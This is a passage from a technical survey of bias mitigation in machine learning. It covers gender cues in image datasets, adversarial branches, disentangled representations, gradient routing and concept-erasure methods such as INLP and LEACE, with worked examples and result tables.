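Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024), in *DPA*, found signs of the first problem in a version of COCO balanced for 12 objects. They trained networks to guess gender while covering more and more of the person. The share of the guess that came from pixels outside the person rose from 46% to 49%. In one example, the network increasingly focused on skis and ski poles, which were not among the labelled objects. Two older measures of amplification, which count only how often labels occur together, stayed at exactly zero.

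### Covering the person

If the background carries little information about gender, covering people should work better than balancing. Wang and colleagues also tried this on COCO, where blacking out faces lowered model leakage only from 70.5% to 69.5%. Blacking out a rectangle around each person lowered it to 64.0%, but the recognition score fell from 58.2 to 47.4, partly because the rectangle also hides objects people are holding.

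In *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022) examined where the remaining information comes from. They removed more and more from photographs and trained a new classifier to guess gender from each version. An AUC above 50% means that what is left still contains a cue to gender.

| What the classifier receives (COCO) | AUC | What the result rules out |
|---|---|---|
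| the full photograph | 93.4% | – |
| the scene, with the person's exact shape covered | 79.6% | that every cue lies in the face, skin or clothes |
| the scene, with a rectangle over the person | 70.8% | that the person's outline supplies all the rest |
| 17 points marking the body's joints and face | 64.8% | that a classifier needs the scene, hair or clothes |
| the same points, centred and scaled to one size | 58.0% | that the points help only through size and position |
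| a blank rectangle where the person was | 58.0% | that a classifier needs the pose |
| the average red, green and blue of the photograph | 58.0% | that a classifier needs any shapes at all |

The cues reflect what people photograph and how. People labelled female filled 18% of the image on average and people labelled male 13%, so even a blank rectangle covering the person gives a clue to the label. The poses the classifier rated most male were small and active, while those it rated most female were large and still. The researchers attribute the colour cue to many of the men being on grassy sports fields, and many of the women being close to the camera and having lighter skin. When they shrank the photographs to 28 by 28 pixels, the AUC was 61.9% in colour and 51.9% in grey, so almost all the remaining information was in the colour.

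The results were similar on OpenImages, another large collection, where classifiers scored 59.1% from average colour and 63.1% from the scene with a rectangle over the person. A classifier trained on COCO with rectangles over the people still reached 60.7% on OpenImages, so the two collections share at least some of these cues.

A cue with an AUC of 58% is weak evidence about any one photograph, but as with browsing histories, weak cues give stronger evidence when combined. A classifier that received only a list of the labelled objects in each COCO photograph reached 75.4%.

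### Is removal infeasible?

Meister and colleagues conclude that removing such cues from these datasets is "largely infeasible", because some of them are also needed to recognise objects. A tennis racket, for example, is a cue to gender but also an object the network is supposed to find. The loss of accuracy when people are covered supports this.

Another of their arguments is less convincing. They studied an adversarial method, which trains a network to hide whatever would let another network guess gender, and found that 76.8% of the pixels it removed were in the background. But the background makes up most of a typical photograph. If a single person fills 13–18% of the image, 82–87% of pixels removed at random would be in the background. The method may therefore have removed pixels from people at a higher rate than from the background, although photographs with several people would change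 this comparison.

The conclusion also applies only to erasing cues. A developer can instead leave the scene intact and break its correlation with gender. In *Resampled Datasets Are Not Enough*, Hirota, Andrews and colleagues (2024) used an image generator to paint a synthetic person over the real one. Each COCO scene then appeared once with a woman and once with a man, so its grass, skis and colours no longer predicted gender, whether or not anyone had labelled them. For each photograph, they generated 30 candidates per gender and chose the one that best matched the description and best kept the original objects and colours.

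They compared the results with those of other remedies, using ResNet-50, a standard image network. Leakage is again the difference between model and dataset.

| Training data or method | Leakage (points) | Recognition score |
|---|---|---|
| original photographs | 13.4 | 66.4 |
| balanced by removing photographs | 12.2 | 58.3 |
| balanced by repeating photographs | 9.7 | 62.6 |
| adversarial training | 3.3 | 63.3 |
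| repainted people only | 7.5 | 66.0 |

Repainting removed almost half of the leakage with very little loss of accuracy, which is strong evidence that developers can weaken these cues without giving up much accuracy. However, the generator learned from web images and has stereotypes of its own. Human raters also judged that objects near the person matched the original in only 57% of the chosen images, compared with 9% without any selection.

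Mixing real and repainted photographs created a new shortcut. Most of the original people were men, so most of the added synthetic people were women, and models learned to associate traces of repainting with women. Hirota and colleagues showed this by repainting random body parts in the test photographs. This reduced the number of men that a ResNet-50 trained on the mixture predicted for every woman from 3.7 to 1.5. The predictions of a model trained entirely on repainted people barely changed, because the traces were equally common for both genders in its training data.

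### When a cue does harm

Meister and colleagues distinguish between cues that exist in a dataset and cues that harm somebody. Their AUC figures show only that a classifier can learn to guess gender. A network trained to find snowboards might ignore the average colour of the photograph, or use it without making more mistakes for either gender. It would do harm if, for example, it often missed snowboards carried by women. The researchers therefore advise developers to compare error rates between groups and, where the scene is a strong cue, between types of scene within each group. They also suggest asking the people affected which cues are acceptable.

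The same cues make harm difficult to measure. Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, examined four collections of photographs that researchers use to test models for gender bias. In samples with equal numbers of men and women, the objects alone predicted gender with 71–81% accuracy. The team then asked models questions such as whether the person pictured was selfish, and compared the answers for men and women before and after small edits to the photographs. Slightly blurring the background changed one model's bias score by 166%. Covering some objects moved another model from least biased to second most biased.

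Those percentages can exaggerate the problem, because a small absolute change becomes a large percentage when the original gap is close to zero. The change in ranking is more worrying for anyone using such a test to choose a model. The study recommends publishing each bias score with its sensitivity to such edits.

For training, Meister and colleagues recommend *fairness-aware* methods, which use group membership explicitly instead of trying to hide it. One option is to train a separate classifier for each group. But the system must know a person's group to choose a classifier, and photographs rarely come with group labels. Having a network guess the group would conflict with the researchers' own argument that predictions of gender from photographs are nearly incoherent, since the network may really be detecting umbrellas or running poses.

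Other methods need group labels only during training. Group DRO, for example, concentrates on whichever group currently has the highest error. It scored 64.1 for recognition and 11.4 for leakage, both worse than repainting. However, it is meant to reduce errors for the worst-served group, which leakage does not measure.

Any method that targets known groups or cues can still miss others. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2026) notes that reducing a model's reliance on one cue may increase its reliance on another. Larger models do not reliably solve this. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 models that link images and text. Model size correlated with performance at 0.68 on ordinary object recognition, 0.48 on a test with one misleading cue, and only 0.05 on a test with several. The size and quality of the training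 data were more consistently related to accuracy for the worst-served group. But developers cannot yet calculate which changes to the data would produce the behaviour they want, according to *Position* (2026), so they still resample and reweight by trial and error.

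## Networks built to keep attributes apart: adversarial branches and disentangled representations

Developers can also leave the data alone and change the network's structure to keep the protected attribute separate from whatever else the network learns. The best-known design adds an *adversarial branch*, a second output trained to predict the protected attribute, while the rest of the network is trained to make that prediction harder.

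### How an adversarial branch works

The network has three parts. An *encoder*, h, turns the input x into a representation. A *target head*, c, predicts the label y from that representation, and an *adversary*, a, predicts the protected attribute z from the same representation. Each training step goes as follows:

1. The encoder computes the representation, and both heads make their predictions from it.
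2. The computer calculates a loss for each head.
3. Each head's weights change to lower that head's own loss.
4. The encoder's weights change to lower the target head's loss and to raise the adversary's.

The last step relies on a *gradient reversal layer* between the encoder and the adversary. A gradient records how the loss would change if each number in the network changed slightly. The layer passes the representation forward unaltered, but multiplies the gradient by −λ on the way back. The combined objective is

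min over h and c, max over a: L(c(h(x)), y) − λ L(a(h(x)), z)

where L is the loss and λ sets how much hiding z counts. Because the adversary's loss has a minus sign, the adversary maximises the whole expression by making its own loss as small as possible.

Suppose that slightly raising one number in the representation would lower the target head's loss at a rate of 0.2 and the adversary's at a rate of 0.5. With λ at 1, the encoder's combined loss would rise at a rate of 0.3, so training lowers the number, even though raising it would help predict the target. With λ at 0.2, the combined loss would fall at a rate of 0.1, so training raises the number.

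Developers discard the adversary after training, so the finished model does not need the protected attribute as input. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) still uses this design and adds a loss that trains a text classifier to predict the human rationale for each label.

### What a fresh classifier recovers

In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) tested whether an attribute is gone when the adversary can do no better than guess it. Some of their networks predicted whether a tweet's deleted emojis had been positive or negative, and others predicted whether the tweet had mentioned another user. "Race" in this study meant African American or Standard American English, which an earlier project had estimated from the author's location and words. Every group was equally common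 under every label, so guessing an attribute would be right 50% of the time.

After training, Elazar and Goldberg froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, the "attacker", to predict the attribute from the representations. The attacker had the same architecture as the adversary and was trained on the same tweets. On the emoji task, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0% after 50 passes through the data, but the attacker reached 56.0%. On tweets not used in the adversarial training, the attacker reached 59.7%.

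| Task | Attribute | Attacker, no adversary in training | Attacker, after adversarial training | Task accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| emoji | race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4%, 64.7% |
| mention | race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2%, 81.5% |
| mention | gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5%, 75.6% |
| mention | age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7%, 72.5% |

With leakage measured as accuracy above 50%, adversarial training removed about three fifths of it in the first row but only a sixth in the third.

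An adversary can fail to predict an attribute that the representation still encodes. In an extreme case, the encoder might set one value in the representation to +1 for one group and −1 for the other. The adversary learns which sign belongs to which group. The reversed gradient then changes the encoder until the signs swap, and the adversary is wrong about everybody. It learns the new rule, and the signs swap again. The adversary's accuracy averages about 50%, yet the group can be identified from the representation almost all the time. A classifier trained afterwards learns the rule easily because the encoder no longer changes.

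Real encoders may not behave this crudely, but the weakness is general. The reversed gradient depends only on the information the current adversary uses, so information it misses can remain in the representation. Elazar and Goldberg found that some of this information probably remains in rare words. The tweets that attackers consistently classified correctly contained rarer words than the tweets they classified correctly only half the time. Training updates a rare word's representation only a few times, so information about the attribute may survive there.

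Strengthening the adversary helped only a little. Training against five adversaries at once lowered the attacker's accuracy on race from 56.0% to 54.8%, but with ten the network could not learn its main task. Raising λ to 5 also kept the network from learning the emoji task, and its accuracy stayed at 50%.

Later experiments had similar results. In *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026), which tested language models that summarise health records, adversarial training reduced a probe's accuracy on patients' recorded gender from 76.9% to 70.0%. The probe was a logistic regression, which is simpler than the two-layer adversary, so the probe's remaining accuracy is unlikely to be due to the adversary being too simple. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) also recovered attributes with a logistic regression after the adversary's own predictions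 had become less accurate. Linear erasure after training needs no adversary and comes with a mathematical guarantee, though only against linear classifiers.

With photographs, researchers can look at what an adversarial method removes. In the case that Meister and colleagues studied, 76.8% of the removed pixels came from the background, about the share expected by chance. The method still blanked a large part of the background, 20.4% on average, and the background contains many of the objects that the main network has to find. If people fill about 15% of each photograph, the method also blanked about a third of the pixels showing them.

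### When the groups really differ

A perfect adversarial branch could cause a different problem. If the representation contained no information about group, the predictions would have the same distribution in every group. That is wrong whenever base rates differ. Suppose the target occurs in 60% of group A and 20% of group B, and the model gives a positive prediction to a share s of each. It makes errors on at least |60% − s| of group A and |s − 20%| of group B. Whatever s is, the two error rates add up to at least 40%. In general,

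error rate in A + error rate in B ≥ |base rate in A − base rate in B|

Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, tested what happens when nearly all information about an attribute is removed. On tabular data, they used normalizing flows, a type of reversible network, because most well-known methods left too much of that information behind. For one test on Dutch census data, they widened the difference in base rates between groups by deleting half the positive cases from the group that had fewer.

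| | Ordinary training | Group hidden from everyone's representation | Group hidden among people with the same label |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC for the target | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| AUC of the best probe for the group | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Gap in positive predictions | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| Gap in error rates | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.03 |

Completely hiding the group equalised the predictions but made the errors much less equal. The version in the last column, which requires representations to match only among people with the same label, removed some of the information about group with almost no loss of accuracy. Parikh and colleagues suspect that earlier studies reported benefits from adversarial training partly because the method had failed to remove all of that information.

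Matching people by label makes sense only if the label is accurate. In the hospital case, the label was the cost of care, so this version would have matched Black patients with healthier White patients. Hiding race completely would have been worse, because the share of Black patients above any cut-off would have equaled their share of the whole sample. That was about 12%, lower than their share above the cut-off under the original algorithm.

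### One number for each factor

An adversarial branch needs training examples labelled with the protected attribute. Researchers hoped to avoid the need for these labels with *disentangled representations*, in which each number corresponds to one factor behind the data, such as an object's colour or size. If a network learned to represent photographs of people this way without labels, a developer could find the number for sex and delete it.

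Most attempts use a *variational autoencoder*. One network, the encoder, compresses an image into a short list of numbers, and a second, the decoder, rebuilds the image from them. Training penalises both errors in the rebuilt image and encoder outputs that stray from a simple distribution, usually a set of independent bell curves.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this cannot work in general without labels or built-in assumptions about the data. The simplest case has two independent factors, z₁ and z₂, that each follow a standard bell curve. Define two mixtures of them:

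u₁ = (z₁ + z₂) / √2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂) / √2

The mixtures are also independent and follow standard bell curves. A decoder that receives u₁ and u₂ can undo the mixing and produce the same images as one that receives z₁ and z₂. No one can identify the correct pair from the images, however many there are, but deleting u₁ would remove part of both factors. The theorem extends this to any set of two or more independent factors with a probability density, and shows that infinitely many such mixtures exist.

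Despite the proof, a method might still succeed if its assumptions happen to suit the data. Locatello and colleagues therefore trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven datasets of simple images. The random seed and the training settings affected the results more than the choice of method. Some models separated the factors well, but the researchers could not identify them without labels for the true factors.

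### Factors that occur together

These experiments used images in which every factor varied independently, whereas in social data occupation varies with sex and neighbourhood varies with race. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2020) tested the same six methods on images in which one pair of factors was correlated. In one collection of three-dimensional shapes, larger objects tended to appear at larger viewing angles.

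They scored how hard it was to separate each pair of factors. At the strongest correlation, size and angle scored 0.38, while the median for the other pairs was 0.09. With no correlation, size and angle scored 0.08. In the typical entangled model, one number in the representation followed the usual combination of size and angle, and another measured departures from it.

When factors are correlated, better training on unlabelled data leads away from the separation that the developer wants. A decoder that receives size and angle as two independent numbers will also generate small objects at large angles, which hardly occur in the data, so it fits the data less well than a decoder that receives a mixture of the two. Träuble and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, only an entangled representation can reach the best fit.

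The researchers found the two entangled numbers, fitted a linear regression that predicted the true size and angle from them, and replaced the numbers with its predictions. With 100 labelled images, this improved the score from 0.38 to 0.17. With 10,000, the score was still 0.15. A few labels were enough because the network had kept the information about both factors and only mixed it. But the linear correction sometimes failed for factors without a natural order, such as colour, and recorded race has no natural order either.

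Training on pairs of images that differed in a single factor also worked, even without labels identifying which factor differed. Many of the resulting models separated the factors perfectly. Such pairs are easy to collect from a video of a moving robot arm, but nobody can photograph the same person as a member of another race. The repainted photographs described earlier come close to such pairs for gender.

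Even perfect separation would leave proxies. If a developer deleted the number for sex, a model could still use the number for occupation instead, as the employer's model used club membership.

### Fixing the direction of an input

A *monotonic shape constraint* is a much narrower kind of built-in rule. It forces a model's output to move in only one direction as a named input rises. A lender could require that, if two applicants differ only in income,

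higher income → predicted risk of default equal or lower

In a linear model, this means the weight on income cannot be positive. In a network, one way to enforce such a rule is to restrict the signs of the weights between the input and the output. *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints* (2020) links these constraints to deontological ethics, which judges an action by whether it follows a rule.

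The constraint requires no data on race or sex. Someone only has to specify an input and the direction in which it may affect the prediction. Without the constraint, a flexible model may learn odd exceptions, such as a higher risk for a certain range of incomes because a few borrowers in that range defaulted. The constraint removes these exceptions but still lets the model use income.

The method can also block a proxy that the developer knows about. In the club example, membership raised the predicted rating by 0.4. If the employer required that membership never raise a rating, the best permitted weight would be zero, which has the same effect as deleting the input. The model could still rely on another proxy. The method also suits tables better than photographs or text, because nobody can say whether a single pixel should raise or lower the prediction.

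### Confining what marked data teach

*Gradient routing* controls which part of a network learns from particular data. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, mark some of the training data and reserve a region of the network for that data. The whole network makes predictions, but a mask blocks or weakens the changes that marked data would cause outside the region. After training, the developer deletes the region.

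In a test on handwritten digits, Cloud and colleagues routed the digits 0–4 to one half of a representation and 5–9 to the other. A new decoder that received only the second half could rebuild 5–9 but produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4.

The region can also learn from related data that nobody marked. When Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" in a language model, the same region came to represent words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento". They call this *absorption*. Their explanation is that features learned from the marked data also improve predictions on related data, which leaves less error to make the rest of the network learn the same thing. They also tried to remove what a model had learned from children's stories that mentioned forests or trees. When some of those stories were unmarked, routing removed more than discarding the marked stories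 before training did, but it also worsened performance on all the other stories.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improved the method by sorting the training data into three kinds:

| Training data | Reserved region | Rest of the network |
|---|---|---|
| marked for removal | learns | takes part but doesn't change |
| marked as safe | switched off | learns to work alone |
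| unmarked | learns | learns |

They used it to remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, which slowed the learning of other subjects by 6%. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tested a related design on models with 50 million to 5 billion weights. They gave subjects such as virology and cybersecurity their own modules, which a developer can delete separately. When half of the labels were missing, deleting a module removed more knowledge than filtering the data did. Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, had not used the design in its production models.

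All these experiments removed languages, subjects or kinds of story, and social patterns are probably harder to remove this way. Virology appears mostly in documents about virology, whereas the association between nurses and women is spread across ordinary sentences about nurses. Routing those sentences to a region of the network and deleting it would also remove knowledge about nursing. Roland and colleagues leave open what happens when labelling errors are not random. A classifier that marks stereotypes would probably make such errors, finding the blunt stereotypes and missing the subtle ones.

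*Learn to be Unlearned* (2026) needs no supplied labels because it automatically groups the training data by meaning before routing them. But a person still has to decide which group to delete, and a stereotype may not form its own group.

### What the developer has to specify

The designs differ mainly in what a developer has to know in advance.

| Design | What the developer supplies | What can remain |
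|---|---|---|
| adversarial branch | the protected attribute for the training examples | clues that the adversary misses |
| disentangled representation | some labels for the correlated factors, or pairs that differ in one factor | proxies among the other factors |
| monotonic constraint | a named input and a permitted direction | the same information in other inputs |
| gradient routing | marks on at least some of the data to remove | anything the region doesn't absorb |

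Unlike balancing, an adversarial branch does not require anyone to list the proxies. Given labels for gender, it can act on skis, grass and children in a photograph, as long as the adversary can use them to predict gender. It does not address social class unless someone has labeled class too. Architecture can at least partly enforce a separation that someone has specified, but it cannot determine which patterns are social or whether the label measures the right thing.

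## Word embeddings: erasing gender from a representation

Only developers who can train the network can add an adversarial branch. Many developers start from representations that someone else has trained, and they can only edit the numbers afterwards. *Concept erasure* changes a representation so that a probe can no longer predict a chosen attribute from it. Researchers developed many of the methods on *word embeddings*, which represent each word as a fixed list of numbers, and they usually chose gender as the attribute to erase.

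### Meaning from neighbouring words

GloVe, a widely used method, starts by counting how often each pair of words occurs close together in a large collection of text. It then gives every word i a list of numbers wᵢ, and a second list vᵢ for its role as a neighbour, and adjusts them until

wᵢ · vⱼ + bᵢ + bⱼ ≈ log(number of times j occurs near i)

The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results, and bᵢ and bⱼ adjust for how common each word is. A typical list has 300 numbers, far too few to record exactly how often a word appears with each of millions of others. Words with similar neighbours therefore get similar lists. Similarity is usually measured by the cosine of the angle between two lists, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

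This procedure can't separate what a word means from how people use it. "Nurse" and "receptionist" appear near many of the same words, partly because both jobs involve dealing with the public and partly because texts about them often mention women. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) note in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* that "male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse", since writers tend to leave common assumptions unsaid. Yet "nurse" is closer to "female" than to "male" in the embedding, because training uses all the words that appear near "nurse".

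Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, tested a GloVe embedding trained on 840 billion words of web text. They borrowed word lists from psychological experiments on unconscious associations. They scored each word by subtracting its average similarity to one set of words, such as unpleasant ones, from its average similarity to another, such as pleasant ones. The effect size is the difference between the average scores of two groups of words, divided by the standard deviation, and can't exceed 2.

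Caliskan and colleagues tested word embeddings for associations already documented in people and found every one. Flower names were closer than insect names to pleasant words, with an effect size of 1.50. Names common among European Americans were closer to pleasant words than names common among African Americans (1.41), and men's names were closer than women's to words about careers rather than family (1.81).

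They also compared the embedding with labour statistics. Across 50 occupations, the strength of the association between an occupation's name and women correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of its American workers who were women in 2015. It is therefore hard to separate the stereotype from the fact in these numbers. In an earlier version of the paper, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) concluded, much like the fairness textbook, that no purely algorithmic method can eliminate prejudice, because it differs from other regularities only in its harmful consequences.

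### Subtracting a direction

Bolukbasi and colleagues worked with an embedding trained on Google News. They took ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son", and subtracted one list in each pair from the other. A single direction accounted for most of the variation in these differences. They called it the gender direction, g, and removed it from every word w that should be neutral:

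new w = w − (w · g) g

Here g has length 1, so w · g measures how far the word's vector points towards one gender. The method then rescales the result to length 1. Words that are gendered by definition, such as "queen", keep their gender. A further step adjusts pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that every neutral word is equally close to both words in the pair. This can remove useful distinctions, since English speakers can "grandfather" a regulation but not "grandmother" one.

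In an invented embedding with two numbers per word, let g be (1, 0), with "she" at (1, 0) and "he" at (−1, 0).

| Word | Before | After subtraction | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 0.8) | (0, 1) |
| receptionist | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 0.6) | (0, 1) |
| engineer | (−0.6, −0.8) | (0, −0.8) | (0, −1) |
| captain | (−0.8, −0.6) | (0, −0.6) | (0, −1) |

All four words are now equally close to "she" and "he". But the second number, which was correlated with gender across these words, still separates them into the same two groups.

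Bolukbasi and colleagues called this problem *indirect bias*. In their embedding, "receptionist" was closer to "softball" than to "football", and they attributed 67% of its similarity to "softball" to the gender direction. That figure includes only the direction's contribution, so it excludes associations like the one measured by the second number in the table.

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) measured how much gender information remained after the correction. From the supposedly neutral words, they took the 500 that had leaned most towards women before the correction and the 500 that had leaned most towards men. They grouped the corrected vectors for these words into two clusters without using gender labels. The clusters matched the words' original lean with 92.5% accuracy, compared with 99.9% before the correction. The researchers also trained a nonlinear classifier on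 1,000 words and tested it on 4,000 others. It predicted the original lean of those words with 88.88% accuracy, compared with 98.25% before.

Another method, which trains the embedding to concentrate gender in one number and then drops that number, did no better overall. Clustering was 85.6% accurate, and the classifier was 96.53% accurate.

Part of the clustering in this test reflects the words' ordinary meanings, since the female group included "bra" and "breastfeeding". The results for professions are harder to explain this way. The correlation between a profession's original gender lean and the number of male-leaning words among its neighbours fell only from 0.747 to 0.606. "Nurse" was no longer closer to explicitly female words than to explicitly male ones, but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg point out that a résumé classifier could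 learn to favour men from such words without using "he" or "she".

### Removing every linear trace

If one direction is not enough, a developer can keep looking for more. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which repeats three steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the attribute from the representation.
2. Remove the direction that the classifier used.
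3. Train a new classifier on what is left, and stop when it can only guess.

In the invented embedding, the second round would remove the second number too, leaving nothing. Real embeddings have many more numbers, so they can go through more rounds. After 35 rounds on GloVe, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-leaning from female-leaning words fell from 100% to 49.3%. Learning the directions from data also worked better than choosing them by hand. Removing ten learned directions lowered accuracy to 54.4%, while removing the directions of ten chosen word pairs lowered it only to 80.7%. But after all 35 rounds, a small neural network could still tell the two groups of words apart with 85.0% accuracy.

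INLP removes more than it needs to. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single projection based on the groups' means hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and disturbed the other relations between words less. *LEACE* (2023) explains, with a proof, why one projection can be enough.

The proof concerns *linear guardedness*. A representation X linearly guards an attribute Z if no linear predictor of Z from X has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss. Squared error and the usual loss for training classifiers are both convex, which means that the average cost of several predictions is never lower than the cost of their average. For two groups, linear guardedness is equivalent to equal means:

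E[X | Z = 1] = E[X | Z = 0]

Equal means are sufficient because any linear predictor then has the same average output in both groups. Replacing all its outputs with this average can't raise a convex loss, so no linear predictor can beat a constant guess. Equal means are also necessary, because if the means differ, a predictor can beat a constant guess by giving a small weight to the direction in which they differ.

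Many edits would equalise the means, including setting every representation to zero. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the linear edit that does so with the smallest average squared change:

r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − μ)

- x is the original representation of one input, r(x) is the edited one, and μ is the average over all inputs.
- W is a *whitening* matrix, which rescales the data so that its numbers are uncorrelated and have equal variance.
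- P keeps only the part of the whitened data that lies in the directions correlated with the attribute. Formally, it projects onto the columns of WΣ, where Σ holds the covariance of each number in x with the attribute.
- W⁺ reverses the whitening.

The formula isolates the part of x that is linearly related to the attribute, converts it back to the original scale and subtracts it. For an attribute with two values, it subtracts a multiple of the difference between the group means.

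The whitening determines the size of that multiple. Suppose the means differ by (2, 1), and the two numbers are uncorrelated, with variances of 4 and 1. For someone whose numbers are a and b above average, LEACE subtracts (0.25a + 0.5b) × (2, 1), which gives an average squared change of 2.5. A right-angled projection would subtract (0.4a + 0.2b) × (2, 1), which also equalises the means but gives an average squared change of 3.4.

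To hide 18 parts of speech in the language model BERT, LEACE removed only 17 dimensions. Even after INLP removed 360, a linear classifier could still do better than guessing. He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that LEACE's guarantee strictly holds only for the data used to fit the eraser. It may not hold exactly for new data.

### Equal means can still give groups away

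Suppose a representation consists of one number. In group A, half the people have +1 and half have −1, while everyone in group B has 0. Both groups have a mean of 0, so the representation is linearly guarded and LEACE does not change it. But the absolute value is 1 for everyone in A and 0 for everyone in B, so a classifier that can compute absolute values can tell the groups apart perfectly.

Even a simple cut-off partly reveals group membership. If the groups are equal in size, assigning everyone above 0.5 to group A and everyone else to group B is right 75% of the time. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the number of mistakes is not a convex loss. Decisions based on a cut-off can also treat the groups unequally. An employer who interviewed everyone above 0.5 would meet half of group A and nobody from group B.

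Researchers test how erasure affects the errors of a classifier that predicts people's professions from *Bias in Bios*, a collection of almost 400,000 online biographies from 28 professions. They compare how often the classifier correctly identifies, for example, female and male surgeons, then combine the gaps for all professions into one score (the root mean square). A score of 0 means the classifier correctly identifies women and men at equal rates in every profession.

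| BERT representations of the biographies | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ravfogel and colleagues, original | 80.9% | 0.184 |
| after INLP | 75.2% | 0.095 |
| *LEACE*, original | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| after LEACE | 77.3% | 0.084 |
| after LEACE, with the profession classifier refitted | 78.1% | 0.158 |

LEACE initially reduced the gap by almost three fifths and lowered accuracy by two points. When the researchers refitted the profession classifier to the edited representations, most of the reduction disappeared, leaving the gap about a fifth smaller than the original.

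The refitted classifier could do this because LEACE equalises the means for women and men overall, but not among nurses or among surgeons. In the INLP experiment, Ravfogel and colleagues trained each gender classifier on people from a single, randomly chosen profession. This pushes the method to remove gender information within professions, and may explain why the gap was smaller even though their procedure also retrains the final classifier. The procedure took 300 rounds and lowered accuracy by more than five points. A proof by He and colleagues shows that when the attribute and target are correlated, equalising the overall means either removes the linear signal about the target or leaves the attribute detectable among people with the same label.

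### Erasing the nonlinear traces

Hiding gender from every possible classifier requires statistical *independence*, which means the whole distribution of representations, not just its mean, must be the same for women and men. One approach is to add nonlinear features, such as the square of each number, before applying linear erasure. Methods based on *kernels* do this implicitly with a very large set of features. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) explains that this protects only against classifiers that are linear in those features, so a classifier that combines them nonlinearly can still predict gender.

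Obliviator instead trains an encoder to reduce HSIC, a measure of dependence that, with a suitable kernel, is zero only when two variables are independent. It also trains the encoder to preserve information relevant to the task.

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, simplified this. Their encoder e turns a representation x into an erased version z = e(x). A decoder d then has to rebuild x from z and the person's recorded gender c, and training minimises

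average of ‖x − d(z, c)‖² + λ × HSIC(z, c)

The first term keeps information in z, and the second removes gender from it. Because the decoder receives gender separately, z can leave gender out without making the reconstruction worse. On Bias in Bios, this method predicted professions more accurately than its competitors at the same level of gender leakage. It also beat a version of Obliviator trained with profession labels, although it used none itself.

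Simai and colleagues prove that perfect reconstruction and independence together remove all information about the attribute and preserve everything else. The proof assumes that everything else is independent of the attribute, an assumption the researchers call idealised. This is false for biographies, because the proportion of women varies by profession. Training on a limited sample may also not achieve perfect independence.

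The example with +1, −1 and 0 shows how complete erasure can remove useful information when this assumption fails. Everyone in group B has the same number, so any function of that number gives them all the same result. To hide the group, the function must give everyone in group A that result too, which deletes the difference between +1 and −1 even if it was useful for predicting the target.

*MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026) rotates the representations and transforms each number so that it follows the same bell curve in every group, then repeats this with new rotations. An earlier method by Saillenfest and a co-author (2025) matches the groups' distributions using projections. MUtE's transformation differs by group, so a classifier first guesses each person's group from the representation. If an employer used MUtE to hide gender, for example, the system would first guess every applicant's gender.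 Wrong guesses prevent the distributions from matching exactly.

*LEACE* conjectures that no method can hide an attribute from every nonlinear classifier without damaging the representation, unless it uses detailed knowledge of how the data arose. In the worst case, the representation could contain the attribute in encrypted form. Still, the classifiers that researchers have tried so far recover much less information about the attribute after the later methods are applied.

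Ravfogel, who also worked on the 2026 autoencoder, warned with colleagues in the INLP paper that removing an attribute may correlate with measures of fairness but is not designed to ensure them. The warning concerned linear erasure, but even a representation perfectly independent of the attribute would force a model into errors wherever base rates differ, as a perfect adversarial branch does.

### Whether later decisions change

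So far, the classifier has received the erased representation directly. More often, developers *fine-tune* a pretrained language model, which means they continue training it on their own task. If stereotypes from pretraining cause the harm, removing them once before fine-tuning ("upstream") would protect everyone who builds on the model.

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) called this the *bias transfer hypothesis* in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* and tested it on RoBERTa, a language model related to BERT. They measured upstream bias by comparing the probabilities the model gave to sentences that paired "she" or "he" with an occupation. They then fine-tuned the model on Bias in Bios with the pronouns removed and measured, for each profession, how often it identified the job correctly for women and for men. Before fine-tuning, they tried removing a bias subspace from the embeddings,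 adding random noise, or replacing the pretrained weights with random ones.

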